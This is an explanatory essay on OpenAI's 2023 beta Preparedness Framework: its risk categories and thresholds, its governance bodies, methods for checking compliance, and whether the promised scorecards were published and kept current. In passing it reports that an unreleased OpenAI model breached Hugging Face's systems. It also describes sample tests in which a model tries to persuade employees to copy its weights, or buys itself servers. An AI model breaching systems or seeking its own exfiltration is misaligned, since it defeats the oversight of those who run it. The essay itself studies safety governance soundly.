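# The procedural promises in OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework and whether they were kept

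## What the 2023 framework was and who was to carry it out

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing its AI models for catastrophic risks and deciding whether it can safely develop and release them. OpenAI published the first version, a 27-page document marked "Beta", on 18 December 2023, and replaced it with a rewritten version on 15 April 2025. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or gravely harm large numbers of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and includes threats to the survival of humanity.

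Part of the beta framework sets rules about risk levels, under which OpenAI may not release a model that scores too high. The rest consists largely of procedural promises, which are commitments to carry out activities such as running tests, updating a scorecard, sending monthly reports, bringing in outside auditors or holding safety drills. The rules depend on these procedures, because a ban on releasing "high"-risk models has no effect unless somebody runs the tests that would reveal a high score.

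### Origins and purpose

In July 2023 OpenAI and other leading AI developers made voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. That autumn, in *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI announced a new team called Preparedness, led by Aleksander Madry, which was to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy". *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), an update for the UK AI Safety Summit dated 26 October, already called the policy the "Preparedness Framework". OpenAI had decided against "Responsible Scaling Policy", Anthropic's name for a similar document, because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without any significant increase in scale, and the policy was to cover those gains too.

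When OpenAI introduced the framework, it already ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4 was the first model to go through it. The board dealt only with releases, while the new framework was also meant to cover development, with tests during training and a rule for when to stop building a model as well as when to withhold it.

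Madry explained the reasoning in a statement and a talk shortly before publication. His *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum on 6 December, described the aim of moving the debate about catastrophic risk from hypothetical scenarios to measurements and forecasts. Three days later, in *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Madry (2023) put more weight on timing. He warned that when a company discovers its model can do something very bad, the harm may already be under way, and security that was adequate a month earlier may no longer keep thieves out. He also argued that anyone who declares a risk "not real yet" needs very good grounds.

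OpenAI launched the framework weeks after a leadership crisis. In November 2023 its board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned later that month with a new initial board chaired by Bret Taylor. Reporters read the framework in light of these events. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) led with the directors' power to hold back a model that management considered safe. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) linked the document to a wider effort to improve governance after the firing and rehiring. OpenAI had already announced in October that the policy would include a governance structure for oversight, so the crisis did not give rise to the framework, though it may have sharpened the passages on the board.

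### A living document, in beta

OpenAI called the framework a living document that it expected to keep revising, and said in its launch announcement that it was adopting an "initial version", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *New OpenAI safety team will have power to block high-risk developments* (2023). Much of the document was unfinished. OpenAI described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and the scorecard was a template with invented ratings and sample test results given as "X%". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, an early reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it was too soon to celebrate an unfinished document, but expected to be happy with the finished version.

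Despite the label, OpenAI was not free to change the text informally. Any team that wanted a change had to write out the new wording, give the evidence for and against it, and submit the case to the same decision process as any other safety question. OpenAI could therefore drop a promise, but only through this process, so the published text is the fair standard for judging what the company did until April 2025.

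### What OpenAI was to measure

The beta framework had four tracked categories of severe risk that OpenAI would measure in its models. Cybersecurity covered the use of a model to break into or disrupt computer systems. CBRN covered help with creating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion covered content that changes what people believe or gets them to act, and included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). Model autonomy covered models that can carry out long chains of actions on their own, up to copying themselves, acquiring resources and doing AI research. A modest example is a model that can rent a server or complete a paid task on the freelancing site Fiverr.

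OpenAI did not regard the list as complete, and it gave the Preparedness team the ongoing task of looking for "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet thought to track. In one early effort, OpenAI held a public contest that offered $25,000 in credits for its models to each of the ten best entries. Hundreds of people entered. The winning ideas included causing plane crashes through radio interference and picking out targets for blackmail. OpenAI later reported that roughly 70% of entrants stressed the models' potential to make malicious actors more persuasive.

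Each category had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. On the CBRN scale, for example, a model at the low level was about as useful to a would-be attacker as a textbook or a search engine. At medium, it gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat. At high, it gave that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. At critical, it could help anyone create a known threat, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or, once connected to laboratory equipment, complete the whole process without a human. A rise in any one category was enough to trigger the framework's procedures.

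A day later, the forum reader who had welcomed the framework worried that the thresholds for high and critical were set so high that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching critical in any category. If so, OpenAI could keep every procedural promise and still let a disastrous model through, because the rules would be too lenient even if the scores were accurate. This objection to the thresholds doesn't bear on whether the company ran the tests and wrote the reports.

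OpenAI planned to score each model twice, before and after mitigations. A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, removing dangerous material from its training data or restricting access to trusted users. The first score was to reflect the worst known case, including versions of the model with extra training for a particular misuse and no safeguards. For the second, OpenAI was to run the same tests on the model with mitigations in place. In the sample scorecard, an imaginary model rates medium for autonomy before mitigations because it can buy itself additional server space with enough supporting software, and low afterwards because it fails to. OpenAI was to use the first score to decide how tightly to guard the model, since someone who stole it could get around the safeguards, and the second to determine what the company could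 do with the model.

Under the framework, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop a model further only if that score was high or below.

Under the second rule, development of a model that was critical without safeguards could continue if mitigations brought it down to high, and work to make a model safer could go on in any case. Some coverage at the time left out these exceptions. SiliconANGLE, for example, reported that all development would stop at critical.

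### Who tests, who advises and who decides

The Preparedness team was to design and run the evaluations, keep the scorecard up to date, forecast how risks would change and report each month to the people above it. It was also to manage the safety drills and arrange outside audits with a team called Trustworthy AI. At launch it had four members, including Madry, who told Axios he expected it to grow to 15 to 20. Four people is a small staff to test every frontier model in four categories, even with help from elsewhere in the company. OpenAI had two other safety teams at the time. Safety Systems worked on abuse of existing products, and Superalignment worked on controlling future systems more capable than people. Madry placed his team between the two, studying how the harm that bad actors could do with AI would change as models improved.

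The team's findings went to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal committee with members from across the company. The SAG was to judge the strength of the evidence and recommend what to do. Its chair made any final decisions for the group, then forwarded each case to OpenAI's leadership with a draft of possible next steps. OpenAI told the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible without compromising safety, and to treat a pause in development or deployment as a last resort that might be necessary. If a severe risk developed quickly, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG for a fast-track review.

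Leadership appointed the SAG's members and its chair, in consultation with the board, and membership was to rotate yearly. So the chief executive had the main say in choosing his own advisers. At Madry's talk, an audience member objected that a committee made up entirely of OpenAI employees had an obvious selection bias. Madry accepted that people with similar experience are prone to groupthink. He replied that the SAG existed to organise the company's internal thinking, that it could take in outside views, and that OpenAI was helping to build a field of third-party auditors. He also said that the group would include people from product and research as well as the safety teams. This widens its expertise but also gives seats to staff whose work depends on releasing models.

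The framework assigned decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defined as the CEO or someone the CEO designated. The board of directors was to receive the relevant documents without having to ask, and it could demand further reports, reverse a decision or order a different course of action. For the accountability measures (audits, outside access to models and safety drills), the SAG chair drew up a recommendation, leadership made the final decision and the board could overrule it. Responsibility for a missed audit or drill would therefore extend beyond the SAG.

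A sentence in brackets considerably limited the SAG's power by allowing leadership to make decisions without its participation, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", that is, to block a decision by delaying it. The clause was not confined to delays or emergencies, although the practical case for it is that a committee that never reaches a view should not be able to paralyse a company, especially in an emergency. Read literally, it allowed the CEO to release a model before the SAG had looked at it, and left the board as the only body that could block the release. The arrangement was still drawing criticism in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), urged OpenAI to remove leadership's ability to override the group.

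The beta framework illustrates the whole process with an example. In its monthly report, the Preparedness team raises a newly trained model's pre-mitigation rating for persuasion to "high". The SAG chair accepts the evidence, so OpenAI cannot release the model without mitigations and must secure it against groups such as foreign disinformation operations. The team consults its colleagues and proposes mitigations, the SAG agrees, and leadership approves the plan. The board sees all the documents and does not intervene. OpenAI releases the model only after further tests rate the mitigated version "medium" and an outside audit confirms the result. Everything except the audit happens inside the company. The framework gave the board access to the reports and decisions, and staff access to redacted versions, but gave the public no such access. Outsiders who want to know whether the process worked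 have to rely mostly on what OpenAI has chosen to publish, on former employees and on the press.

OpenAI set up the SAG. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described it as an established body that evaluates risk levels, thresholds and mitigation strategies. In December 2025 the company was advertising for a new head of preparedness to run the framework (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Neither account would show that anyone neglected the beta framework's promises while they were in force, because the dispute concerns a period more than a year after that framework lapsed.

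### Timeline

- **18 December 2023.** OpenAI publishes the beta framework, with a sample scorecard but no real results.
- **August 2024.** The first scorecard with real results appears in the system card for GPT-4o. A system card is the document in which OpenAI publishes its safety testing of a model or product.
- **15 April 2025.** OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announces the rewritten version, which reduces the four risk levels to two, high and critical, and no longer tracks persuasion.
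- **18 August 2026.** OpenAI announces a further rewrite in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, appeared to be close to the critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes most of the existing document as dating back to 2023. Two weeks later OpenAI was still applying that document: OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, names Astra as the first model that the company has designated critical.

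## Turning the text into promises that can be checked

To judge whether OpenAI kept its procedural promises, a reviewer has to find them in the beta framework, work out when each was due and decide what would count as keeping it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own safety frameworks remain limited, partly because the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

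In a compliance review, the reviewer checks only whether a company does what its framework promises, such as whether OpenAI held a safety drill. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which examines whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to contain the risks. The complaint that OpenAI set its high and critical thresholds too high is a matter of adequacy.

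### The promises and their wording

Most of the promises are in the framework's chapters on the scorecard and on governance. One appears only in OpenAI's launch announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* (2023) quotes at length. By November 2026 the announcement's old address led to a general OpenAI page, *Safety at every step*, that didn't include the original text, so readers now depend on copies for the wording.

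In the table, quoted words are OpenAI's, and "BoD" is its abbreviation for the board of directors. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A fine-tuned model has had extra training for a particular purpose. An escape clause is any wording that let OpenAI do less, or do it later, without breaking the promise.

| Promise | Operative words | Who owed it | How often | Escape clause |
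|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | "maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" | Preparedness team | "Regularly" | No fixed interval |
| Testing schedule | Test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change" | Preparedness team | Before, during and after training, including at every ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" | "As often as needed" |
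| Worst-case tests | Test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Preparedness team | In pre-mitigation testing | Only the "worst known case" |
| Tests after mitigations | "run the same evaluations" | Preparedness team | Once mitigations are in place | None |
| Search for unknown dangers | "continually run a process for identification and analysis" | Preparedness team | Continually | No required output |
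| Forecasts | "forecasting potential changes to catastrophic risk levels" | Preparedness team | In the monthly report | Early warnings "as needed" |
| Monthly report | "a monthly report (sent to the SAG, Leadership and BoD)" | Preparedness team | Monthly | The SAG chair, leadership or board "can adjust this cadence as needed" |
| Rotation of advisers | "SAG membership will rotate yearly" | Leadership | Yearly | Leadership may reappoint members |
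| Papers for the board | "will receive appropriate documentation" | SAG chair, for cases sent to leadership; otherwise nobody named | With each case | "Appropriate" |
| Internal visibility | "documented and visible to the BoD and within OpenAI" | Nobody named | For all reports and decisions | "Redactions as needed" |
| Changes to the framework | "a summary of evidence supporting the change (and evidence against)" | Team proposing the change | With each change | None |
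| Emergency procedure | "maintaining a fast-track process for handling emergency scenarios" | SAG | At all times | The Preparedness team "can" request it, but need not |
| Third-party audits | "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties" | Preparedness and Trustworthy AI teams | "At a cadence specified by the SAG", or on request from leadership or the board | No minimum frequency |
| Outside access | "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" | Nobody named | With model releases | No minimum level of access |
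| Safety drills | "will call for safety drills at a recommended minimum yearly basis" | SAG calls for them; Preparedness team manages them | Yearly | "Recommended"; leadership decides |
| Public updates | "we plan to share updates externally" | OpenAI | Not stated | "Plan"; only in the announcement |

Some of these phrases need interpreting before anyone can check them. It is fairer to treat the drill promise as a promise to hold drills, although its literal wording obliges the SAG only to call for them. Because leadership had the final decision, the SAG could have met the literal wording by calling for a drill every year, even if nobody ever held one. That would defeat OpenAI's stated purpose for drills, which was to build "muscle memory" through practice. OpenAI also wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness team "will conduct regular safety drills".

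OpenAI wrote in the framework that outsiders "will" audit the evaluations, but it left the frequency to its own advisory group. In the announcement, it said only that it expected to have audits. Two example scenarios at the end of the framework add a condition, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a plain-text copy in an archive of AI policies, omits these scenarios. Because both scenarios are illustrations, the condition is better understood as a possible excuse for a missing audit than as a term of the promise. To use that excuse, OpenAI would have to show that it had looked for auditors.

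Readers could reasonably expect OpenAI to publish a current scorecard, although it never expressly promised to do so in the framework. The framework was public, and its guide to reading the document describes the scorecard section as one "in which we will indicate our current assessments". OpenAI also planned to share updates externally. Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that it was vital for AI companies to meet safety requirements that included publishing evaluation results, a remark that Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, later quoted back to him in a letter. The same expectation did not extend to the detailed reports behind the scorecard. Mowshowitz commented at the time that a commitment to publish them "would be even better".

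### What fell due in 484 days

The beta framework was in force for 484 days, or just under sixteen months.

To keep its promise, OpenAI had to run at least one safety drill in that time, by 18 December 2024. A second would have been due in December 2025, eight months after the company replaced the text.

OpenAI also had to produce about fifteen monthly reports, if the first was due in January 2024 and nobody changed the interval. The SAG chair, leadership or the board could have changed it, and an outsider would probably never have learned of the change. Quarterly reporting, for instance, would have required only five reports. Fewer than fifteen reports would therefore show a breach only if nobody had authorised a longer interval.

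One rotation of the SAG was due around the end of 2024, depending on when leadership appointed the first members. Leadership could reappoint people for continuity, so keeping some members would not break the promise. Reappointing the whole group would be harder to defend, because OpenAI had said it wanted "fresh and timely perspectives".

The promise of audits doesn't imply a specific number, because the SAG could have set an interval longer than the framework's whole life. But a promise that outsiders "will" audit the evaluations means nothing if zero audits can satisfy it, so the lowest sensible bar is one audit of real scorecard results before April 2025. The first real scorecard appeared in August 2024, about eight months before that deadline. An audit counts only if the outsiders reproduced OpenAI's findings or reviewed its methods. External testing, in which outsiders run their own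 tests on a model, is a useful check on the model but does not by itself show that OpenAI reported its own results accurately.

The remaining duties depended on events. OpenAI had to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. An outsider would need details of the training runs to count those occasions. The scorecard was to show "current" risk levels, and a practical test of that is whether it covered each new frontier model by its release.

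### Three ways of assessing compliance

A reviewer who has a list of promises still needs a method for marking them. Homewood and colleagues describe three.

The simplest method is to grade each commitment as written in the framework. The grade can be a pass or fail, a degree of compliance (such as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant) or, less commonly, a degree of confidence that the company has complied. Grading takes little work, and readers can easily compare the result with the original text. But vague commitments leave a lot to interpretation, and a grade gives the company little guidance on how to improve.

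To build a control framework, the company or a firm it hires turns the commitments into objectives, then into specific controls that a reviewer can find present or absent. Homewood and colleagues give the example of an objective to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The controls include two named staff members who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of the threats and a check-in meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random set of controls and notes any that are missing. Finance and technology companies commonly use this method. It gives precise results, but it costs more to set up, and rigid controls can make it harder to respond to new risks.

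A process maturity framework measures how well a company carries out each process. The levels here are "reactive", "repeatable", "defined & managed", "sustained" and "optimized". For example, if a company commits to forecasting when models will reach dangerous capabilities, at the lowest level it makes few forecasts or none. At the middle level, which is often the target, it forecasts consistently and management fully uses the results in its decisions. At the top level, its forecasts consistently match those of the best human forecasters. This method can handle complex or poorly defined processes and encourages steady improvement, but it's expensive and may put too much weight on process where a single fix would do.

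The drill promise shows how much these methods differ in the access they require. To grade it, a reviewer needs to know whether OpenAI held a drill by December 2024. A reviewer using a control framework might look for a named organiser, a written scenario and a record of follow-up actions. One doing a maturity assessment would need to see whether OpenAI repeated its drills and learned from them.

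Grading each promise is the only workable option for a reviewer outside OpenAI. Homewood and colleagues list the kinds of information a reviewer could use and rate how confidential each is. Only two are public: a company's published outputs, and access to its models through an API, which lets outside programs use them. They rate evaluation results as highly confidential and board minutes as moderately confidential. Nobody can sample OpenAI's controls or measure the maturity of its processes from press releases and system cards. Grading also ties the verdict to OpenAI's own words. A reviewer who invented controls for the company might judge it against promises it never made.

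The main weakness of grading is that it leaves room for interpretation. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem by splitting the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the original. They then scored 16 companies on their public disclosures up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, against an average of 53%. Splitting promises into short verbatim excerpts also works well for the beta framework, but yes-or-no scoring doesn't, because it can't show that OpenAI kept a promise late or only for some models.

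### Evidence and verdicts

Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on an indicator whenever they found no adequate public documentation. They acknowledged that a company might have done the work without publishing proof, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required publication. The lowest average score, 17%, was for the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies have good reasons not to describe that security in public, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect.

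The same problem affects most of the beta framework. A reader can learn from missing evidence only to the extent that keeping the promise would have left some. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI held a drill, and a 10% chance that a drill would have become public. If no sign of one appears, the probability that it took place falls only to about 47%. For something that would have become public 95% of the time, the same lack of evidence lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but the difference is real, because a company can hold a drill entirely in-house. If a careful search finds no published scorecard, OpenAI almost certainly did not publish one.

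The search has to be careful. Wang and colleagues found that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep, as happened with OpenAI's launch announcement.

Audits fall between drills and scorecards in how easily outsiders can check them. OpenAI did not promise to publish the results, but an audit involves at least one outside organisation, which might mention the work or answer a question about it. Silence about audits is therefore stronger evidence that they didn't happen than silence about monthly reports, which only had to circulate within OpenAI.

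Even direct questions from politicians may not reveal internal steps. In 2026 Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI who had classified the models involved in security incidents during testing, on what date and at what level. A follow-up letter listed the question as still unanswered. This exchange concerns the 2025 framework and proves nothing about the earlier promises, but it is a recent example of how little outsiders can see of OpenAI's internal process.

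OpenAI's own statements count as evidence, but a dated account of a particular event is worth more than a general description of a process. A sentence about how the SAG reviews models does not show that it received fifteen monthly reports. Accounts by former employees and journalists also count, though their weight depends on how close the person was to the events. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and media reports, partly so that companies would control their own scores. That rule would be too strict for the beta framework, because a company rarely publishes evidence that it has broken a promise.

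Five verdicts cover the possible outcomes:

- Kept: public evidence shows that OpenAI did what it promised, by the due date if there was one.
- Kept late or in part: OpenAI did it after the due date, or only for some of the models, risks or months that the promise covered. A drill in February 2025 would count as late. One in 2026 would not count at all, because the promise had lapsed by then.
- No public evidence: nothing public shows either that OpenAI did it or that it did not. The company may have kept the promise in private.
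- Broken: public evidence shows that OpenAI did not do it. For a public duty, the missing publication is enough. For a private one, it takes an admission, a document or a credible witness.
- Withdrawn: OpenAI removed the promise from the text.

A promise that OpenAI dropped can have two verdicts, one of the others for the beta period and "withdrawn" for the time since. For example, OpenAI says in the change log of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it is deprioritising safety drills. That released it from later drills but not from the one due four months earlier.

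### Whether a beta binds anybody

A defender of OpenAI could object that the framework shouldn't be judged as a finished policy, because the company labelled it a beta and left much of it unfinished. On this view, it was a draft of what OpenAI would one day promise.

The objection is right about the law, because the framework was a voluntary policy with no penalties for a breach. But it poorly describes what OpenAI told people. In the launch announcement, OpenAI said it was "adopting" the initial version. Five months later, in a safety update for an AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) referred to the framework "we developed and adopted last year" and listed testing under it first among ten "practices we actively use and improve upon". The list also included the framework's decision-making structure, which OpenAI described in the present tense.

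OpenAI later presented the framework to governments and the public as a working policy rather than a draft, and took credit for it. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) calls it "the current Framework" and reports that the company had established "a governance structure to uphold procedural commitments". When OpenAI announced the replacement in April 2025, it listed six releases, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, with which it had published findings under the old version. These statements don't prove that OpenAI kept any particular promise.

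One passage in the 2025 framework seems to support the objection. In it, OpenAI says it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no operational part in its preparedness work. Yet "medium" was the highest score at which the beta allowed a release, and OpenAI had cited that limit in both its 2024 and 2025 updates. Most likely, only the line between medium and high ever affected a decision. If so, OpenAI made no practical use of the distinction between low and medium, but it did use the rest of the framework.

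The beta label justifies some leniency about rough thresholds, unfinished tests and perhaps a slow start in the first few months. But it is a poor excuse for missing a yearly drill, which didn't require settled science and which OpenAI had given itself twelve months to run.

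## Whether the scorecard was published and kept up to date

In the beta framework, OpenAI promised a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated)" scorecard. The template has a row for each of the four tracked categories, with ratings before and after mitigations, and a fifth row for "unknown unknowns".

OpenAI also outlined the evidence behind the rating in each of the four categories, with a sentence or two on what the model can do and a list of sample tests, 21 in all. One cybersecurity test measures how much better people do in a hacking contest when they have ChatGPT's help. In one persuasion test, a model tries to convince employees to copy its weights to a new location. Another persuasion entry gives the share of users who use the model for political persuasion. OpenAI could measure this only once people were using the model, so the scorecard was meant to track models after release as well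 as before.

### Publication or only upkeep

Whether OpenAI promised to publish the scorecard is disputed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* (2024) that the company had committed to maintain a "public scorecard" with a rating for each category. OpenAI didn't use the word "public" in the passages he relied on, so his reading depends on the guide to the framework, which puts OpenAI's current assessments in the scorecard section of a public document.

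Stein-Perlman also thought OpenAI was supposed to describe its evaluations in the same section, though he conceded that the text was less explicit about this. OpenAI deferred "specific details on evaluations to the Scorecard section" and added in brackets that "this section" would be updated frequently. That sentence is in the chapter on risk categories, so "this section" could mean either that chapter or the Scorecard section.

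OpenAI can reasonably be read as having promised only to keep the scorecard up to date. It wrote that it would "maintain" and "update" the scorecard, but never that it would publish it, and it gave the job to the Preparedness team, whose reports were internal. Changes to the scorecard were to go through the same internal process as other safety decisions, which gave the public no access. A practical argument for this reading is that the team was to test models during training, so a complete and current public scorecard would have revealed to competitors and potential thieves what OpenAI's unreleased models could do.

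The two readings are compatible if OpenAI was supposed to keep a working scorecard inside the company and publish current ratings for the models it had released. OpenAI could then follow the guide's wording without revealing unfinished models. Some delay in publishing would also be excusable, but leaving invented ratings in place for as long as the framework was in force would not. OpenAI never replaced the template in the framework document, and it published its real ratings elsewhere.

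OpenAI's later conduct suggests that the scorecard was meant to be published. When OpenAI released its first full set of ratings, in the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), it announced that it was publishing the card "together with the Preparedness Framework scorecard". It would have had little reason to present the scorecard that way if it regarded it as a purely internal tool. Stein-Perlman also argued from the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which don't depend on the framework's wording. OpenAI had promised to publish a report on every significant new public model, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. That commitment doesn't mention a scorecard, but OpenAI could not keep all its test results private without breaking it.

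### The first real ratings

OpenAI launched the framework without real ratings, and it published none for the models it was already selling, such as GPT-4 Turbo. It published its first result on 13 May 2024, when it released GPT-4o and wrote on the launch page that the model "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories".

That sentence was consistent with sixteen different scorecards, because each of the four categories could have been low or medium. Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI had not decided whether the model was low or medium in some categories, but his complaint did not depend on this.

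OpenAI added a short section headed "Risk Scorecard" near the bottom of the GPT-4o page between 24 and 26 July, according to archived copies that Stein-Perlman compared. In it, OpenAI explained that a model's overall rating is the highest it receives in any category, and rated GPT-4o medium overall, both before and after mitigations. Since each of the four categories could be low or medium, the overall rating ruled out only the possibility that all four were low.

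OpenAI labelled the section "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before it released GPT-4o and 79 days before the first archived copy that includes the section. OpenAI most likely finished the assessment on 8 May and posted the text much later. If so, the company already knew the overall rating when it launched GPT-4o, and a lack of results cannot explain why it waited until July to publish the rating.

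About a week after the section appeared, Stein-Perlman published his complaint. He argued that OpenAI had promised a rating for each category but had supplied a single overall rating, without explaining how it had tested the model. He was most frustrated that OpenAI took credit for implementing the framework without acknowledging the gap. If the company had admitted that it was behind schedule and explained its plan, he wrote, "that would probably be fine".

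OpenAI published the system card five days later, on 8 August 2024. GPT-4o scored low in three categories and "borderline medium" in persuasion.

| Date | What OpenAI had published | Days since the beta framework | Days since GPT-4o's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | No category above medium | 147 | 0 |
| 26 July 2024 (first archived copy) | Medium overall | 221 | 74 |
| 8 August 2024 | A rating for each category, with test results | 234 | 87 |

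The 234-day wait lasted almost half the time the beta framework was in force. The 87 days matter more for a user of GPT-4o, because a "current" rating is meant to be available while people decide how far to trust a model. OpenAI had a partial excuse, since much of the card concerns the model's speech features, which outside testers were still examining in late June and which OpenAI was offering only in a limited trial when the card came out. But people had been using GPT-4o for text since May, and OpenAI could have published a table of four ratings before the work on speech was finished.

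Stein-Perlman updated his post the same day. He wrote that the card had most of what he wanted, though it was "kinda light on details" about the framework's tests, and he thanked OpenAI for "the scorecard they promised". In a separate post, *GPT-4o system card*, he wrote that it had not previously been clear that OpenAI would put this material in a system card. He had objected to the delay and the missing detail, but he accepted a system card as a suitable place for the scorecard.

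Two parts of the template were still missing. One was the column for ratings after mitigations. OpenAI reported only that the SAG had recommended its category ratings for GPT-4o "before mitigations". In this case readers can infer the missing ratings. Mitigations could not have improved the three low ratings, because low is the bottom of the scale. OpenAI had stated in July that the model was still medium overall after mitigations, so persuasion must have stayed at medium. Readers therefore lost no important information about GPT-4o, but they had to combine two documents to get it.

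The other omission was the row for "unknown unknowns". Stein-Perlman did not mind, because the row had never made sense to him. A danger that nobody has identified is indeed hard to rate, but OpenAI could have used the row to report whether its search for new kinds of risk had found anything. In its February 2025 update, OpenAI still listed "unknown unknowns" among the risks that the framework covered and wrote that it evaluated each risk "through a dynamic Scorecard", although none of the scorecards it had published by then included that row.

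### The scorecards up to April 2025

After GPT-4o, OpenAI published ratings in the system cards for its main new models. These included the o1 models, which first appeared as o1-preview, and the smaller o3-mini, all reasoning models trained to work through a problem before answering. They also included deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, and GPT-4.5, a larger general-purpose model released as a research preview.

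| Model | Scorecard published | Cybersecurity | CBRN | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 August 2024 | Low | Low | Medium (borderline) | Low |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
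| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |

OpenAI also published Preparedness findings for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. Not every system card counted as a scorecard. In February 2025 OpenAI listed the video generator Sora among its products with system cards, but in April it left Sora out of its list of releases with Preparedness findings.

OpenAI published four of the six scorecards in the table on the day it released the model. It published GPT-4o's 87 days after release, and deep research's 23 days after some paying users got access. Over seven months, readers could see from the scorecards that CBRN, autonomy and cybersecurity had each reached medium for the first time, and that no published rating had reached high.

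### One card per release

Whether these cards count as a "frequently updated" scorecard depends on what OpenAI was supposed to update. OpenAI issued the six scorecards over 203 days starting in August 2024, or about one every six weeks, which is a good record judged by frequency alone.

Each card covers a new model, and OpenAI is not known to have changed any model's rating after release while the beta framework was in force. The closest thing to an update is the o1 card, which came twelve weeks after the o1-preview card and gave the same ratings. OpenAI revised GPT-4o several times after August 2024 under the same name, but did not issue a new scorecard.

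The scorecard can need updating between model releases, even though a released model doesn't become more capable by itself. OpenAI recognized this in the framework, which lists observed misuse and testing by the wider community among the sources of scorecard updates. Both continue after release. In the framework's second example, the Preparedness team raises its forecast for cybersecurity after the discovery of a much better way to prompt models. A model's dangerous abilities can also grow when people connect it to new tools. Re-rating released models would have caught such changes.

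The beta scorecard was also a single table for the whole company, designed to track "our current pre-mitigation model risk". By July 2024 OpenAI was writing of "scorecards for our models", in the plural. On 25 February 2025 it rated deep research medium in all four categories. Two days later it published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which rates that model low for cybersecurity and autonomy and reports no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. Somebody who looked only at the newer card would have concluded that OpenAI's cybersecurity risk was low, even though the company was also offering deep research. A company-wide scorecard would have shown medium in every category.

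The promise to publish the scorecard is best rated "kept late or in part", because OpenAI published ratings by category only from August 2024, and only one set per release. There is no public evidence that it updated the ratings between releases. OpenAI almost certainly published no updated table, though the Preparedness team may have kept a current scorecard inside the company. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it used a "dynamic Scorecard", which suggests the team did, but the statement is general and includes no dates or changed ratings.

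### From scorecard to Capabilities Reports

OpenAI renamed the scorecard when it replaced the framework on 15 April 2025. The new framework refers to "Capabilities Reports (formerly known as the 'Preparedness Scorecard')". A Capabilities Report is an internal document in which staff assess whether a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) with a Safeguards Report, which covers how well OpenAI has limited the risks.

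OpenAI promised to keep publishing its "Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". This explicit promise to publish settles the dispute over the beta's wording. It ties publication to releases and does not commit OpenAI to keeping a public table current between them. OpenAI had worked that way since August 2024, so the rewrite largely changed the promise to match existing practice.

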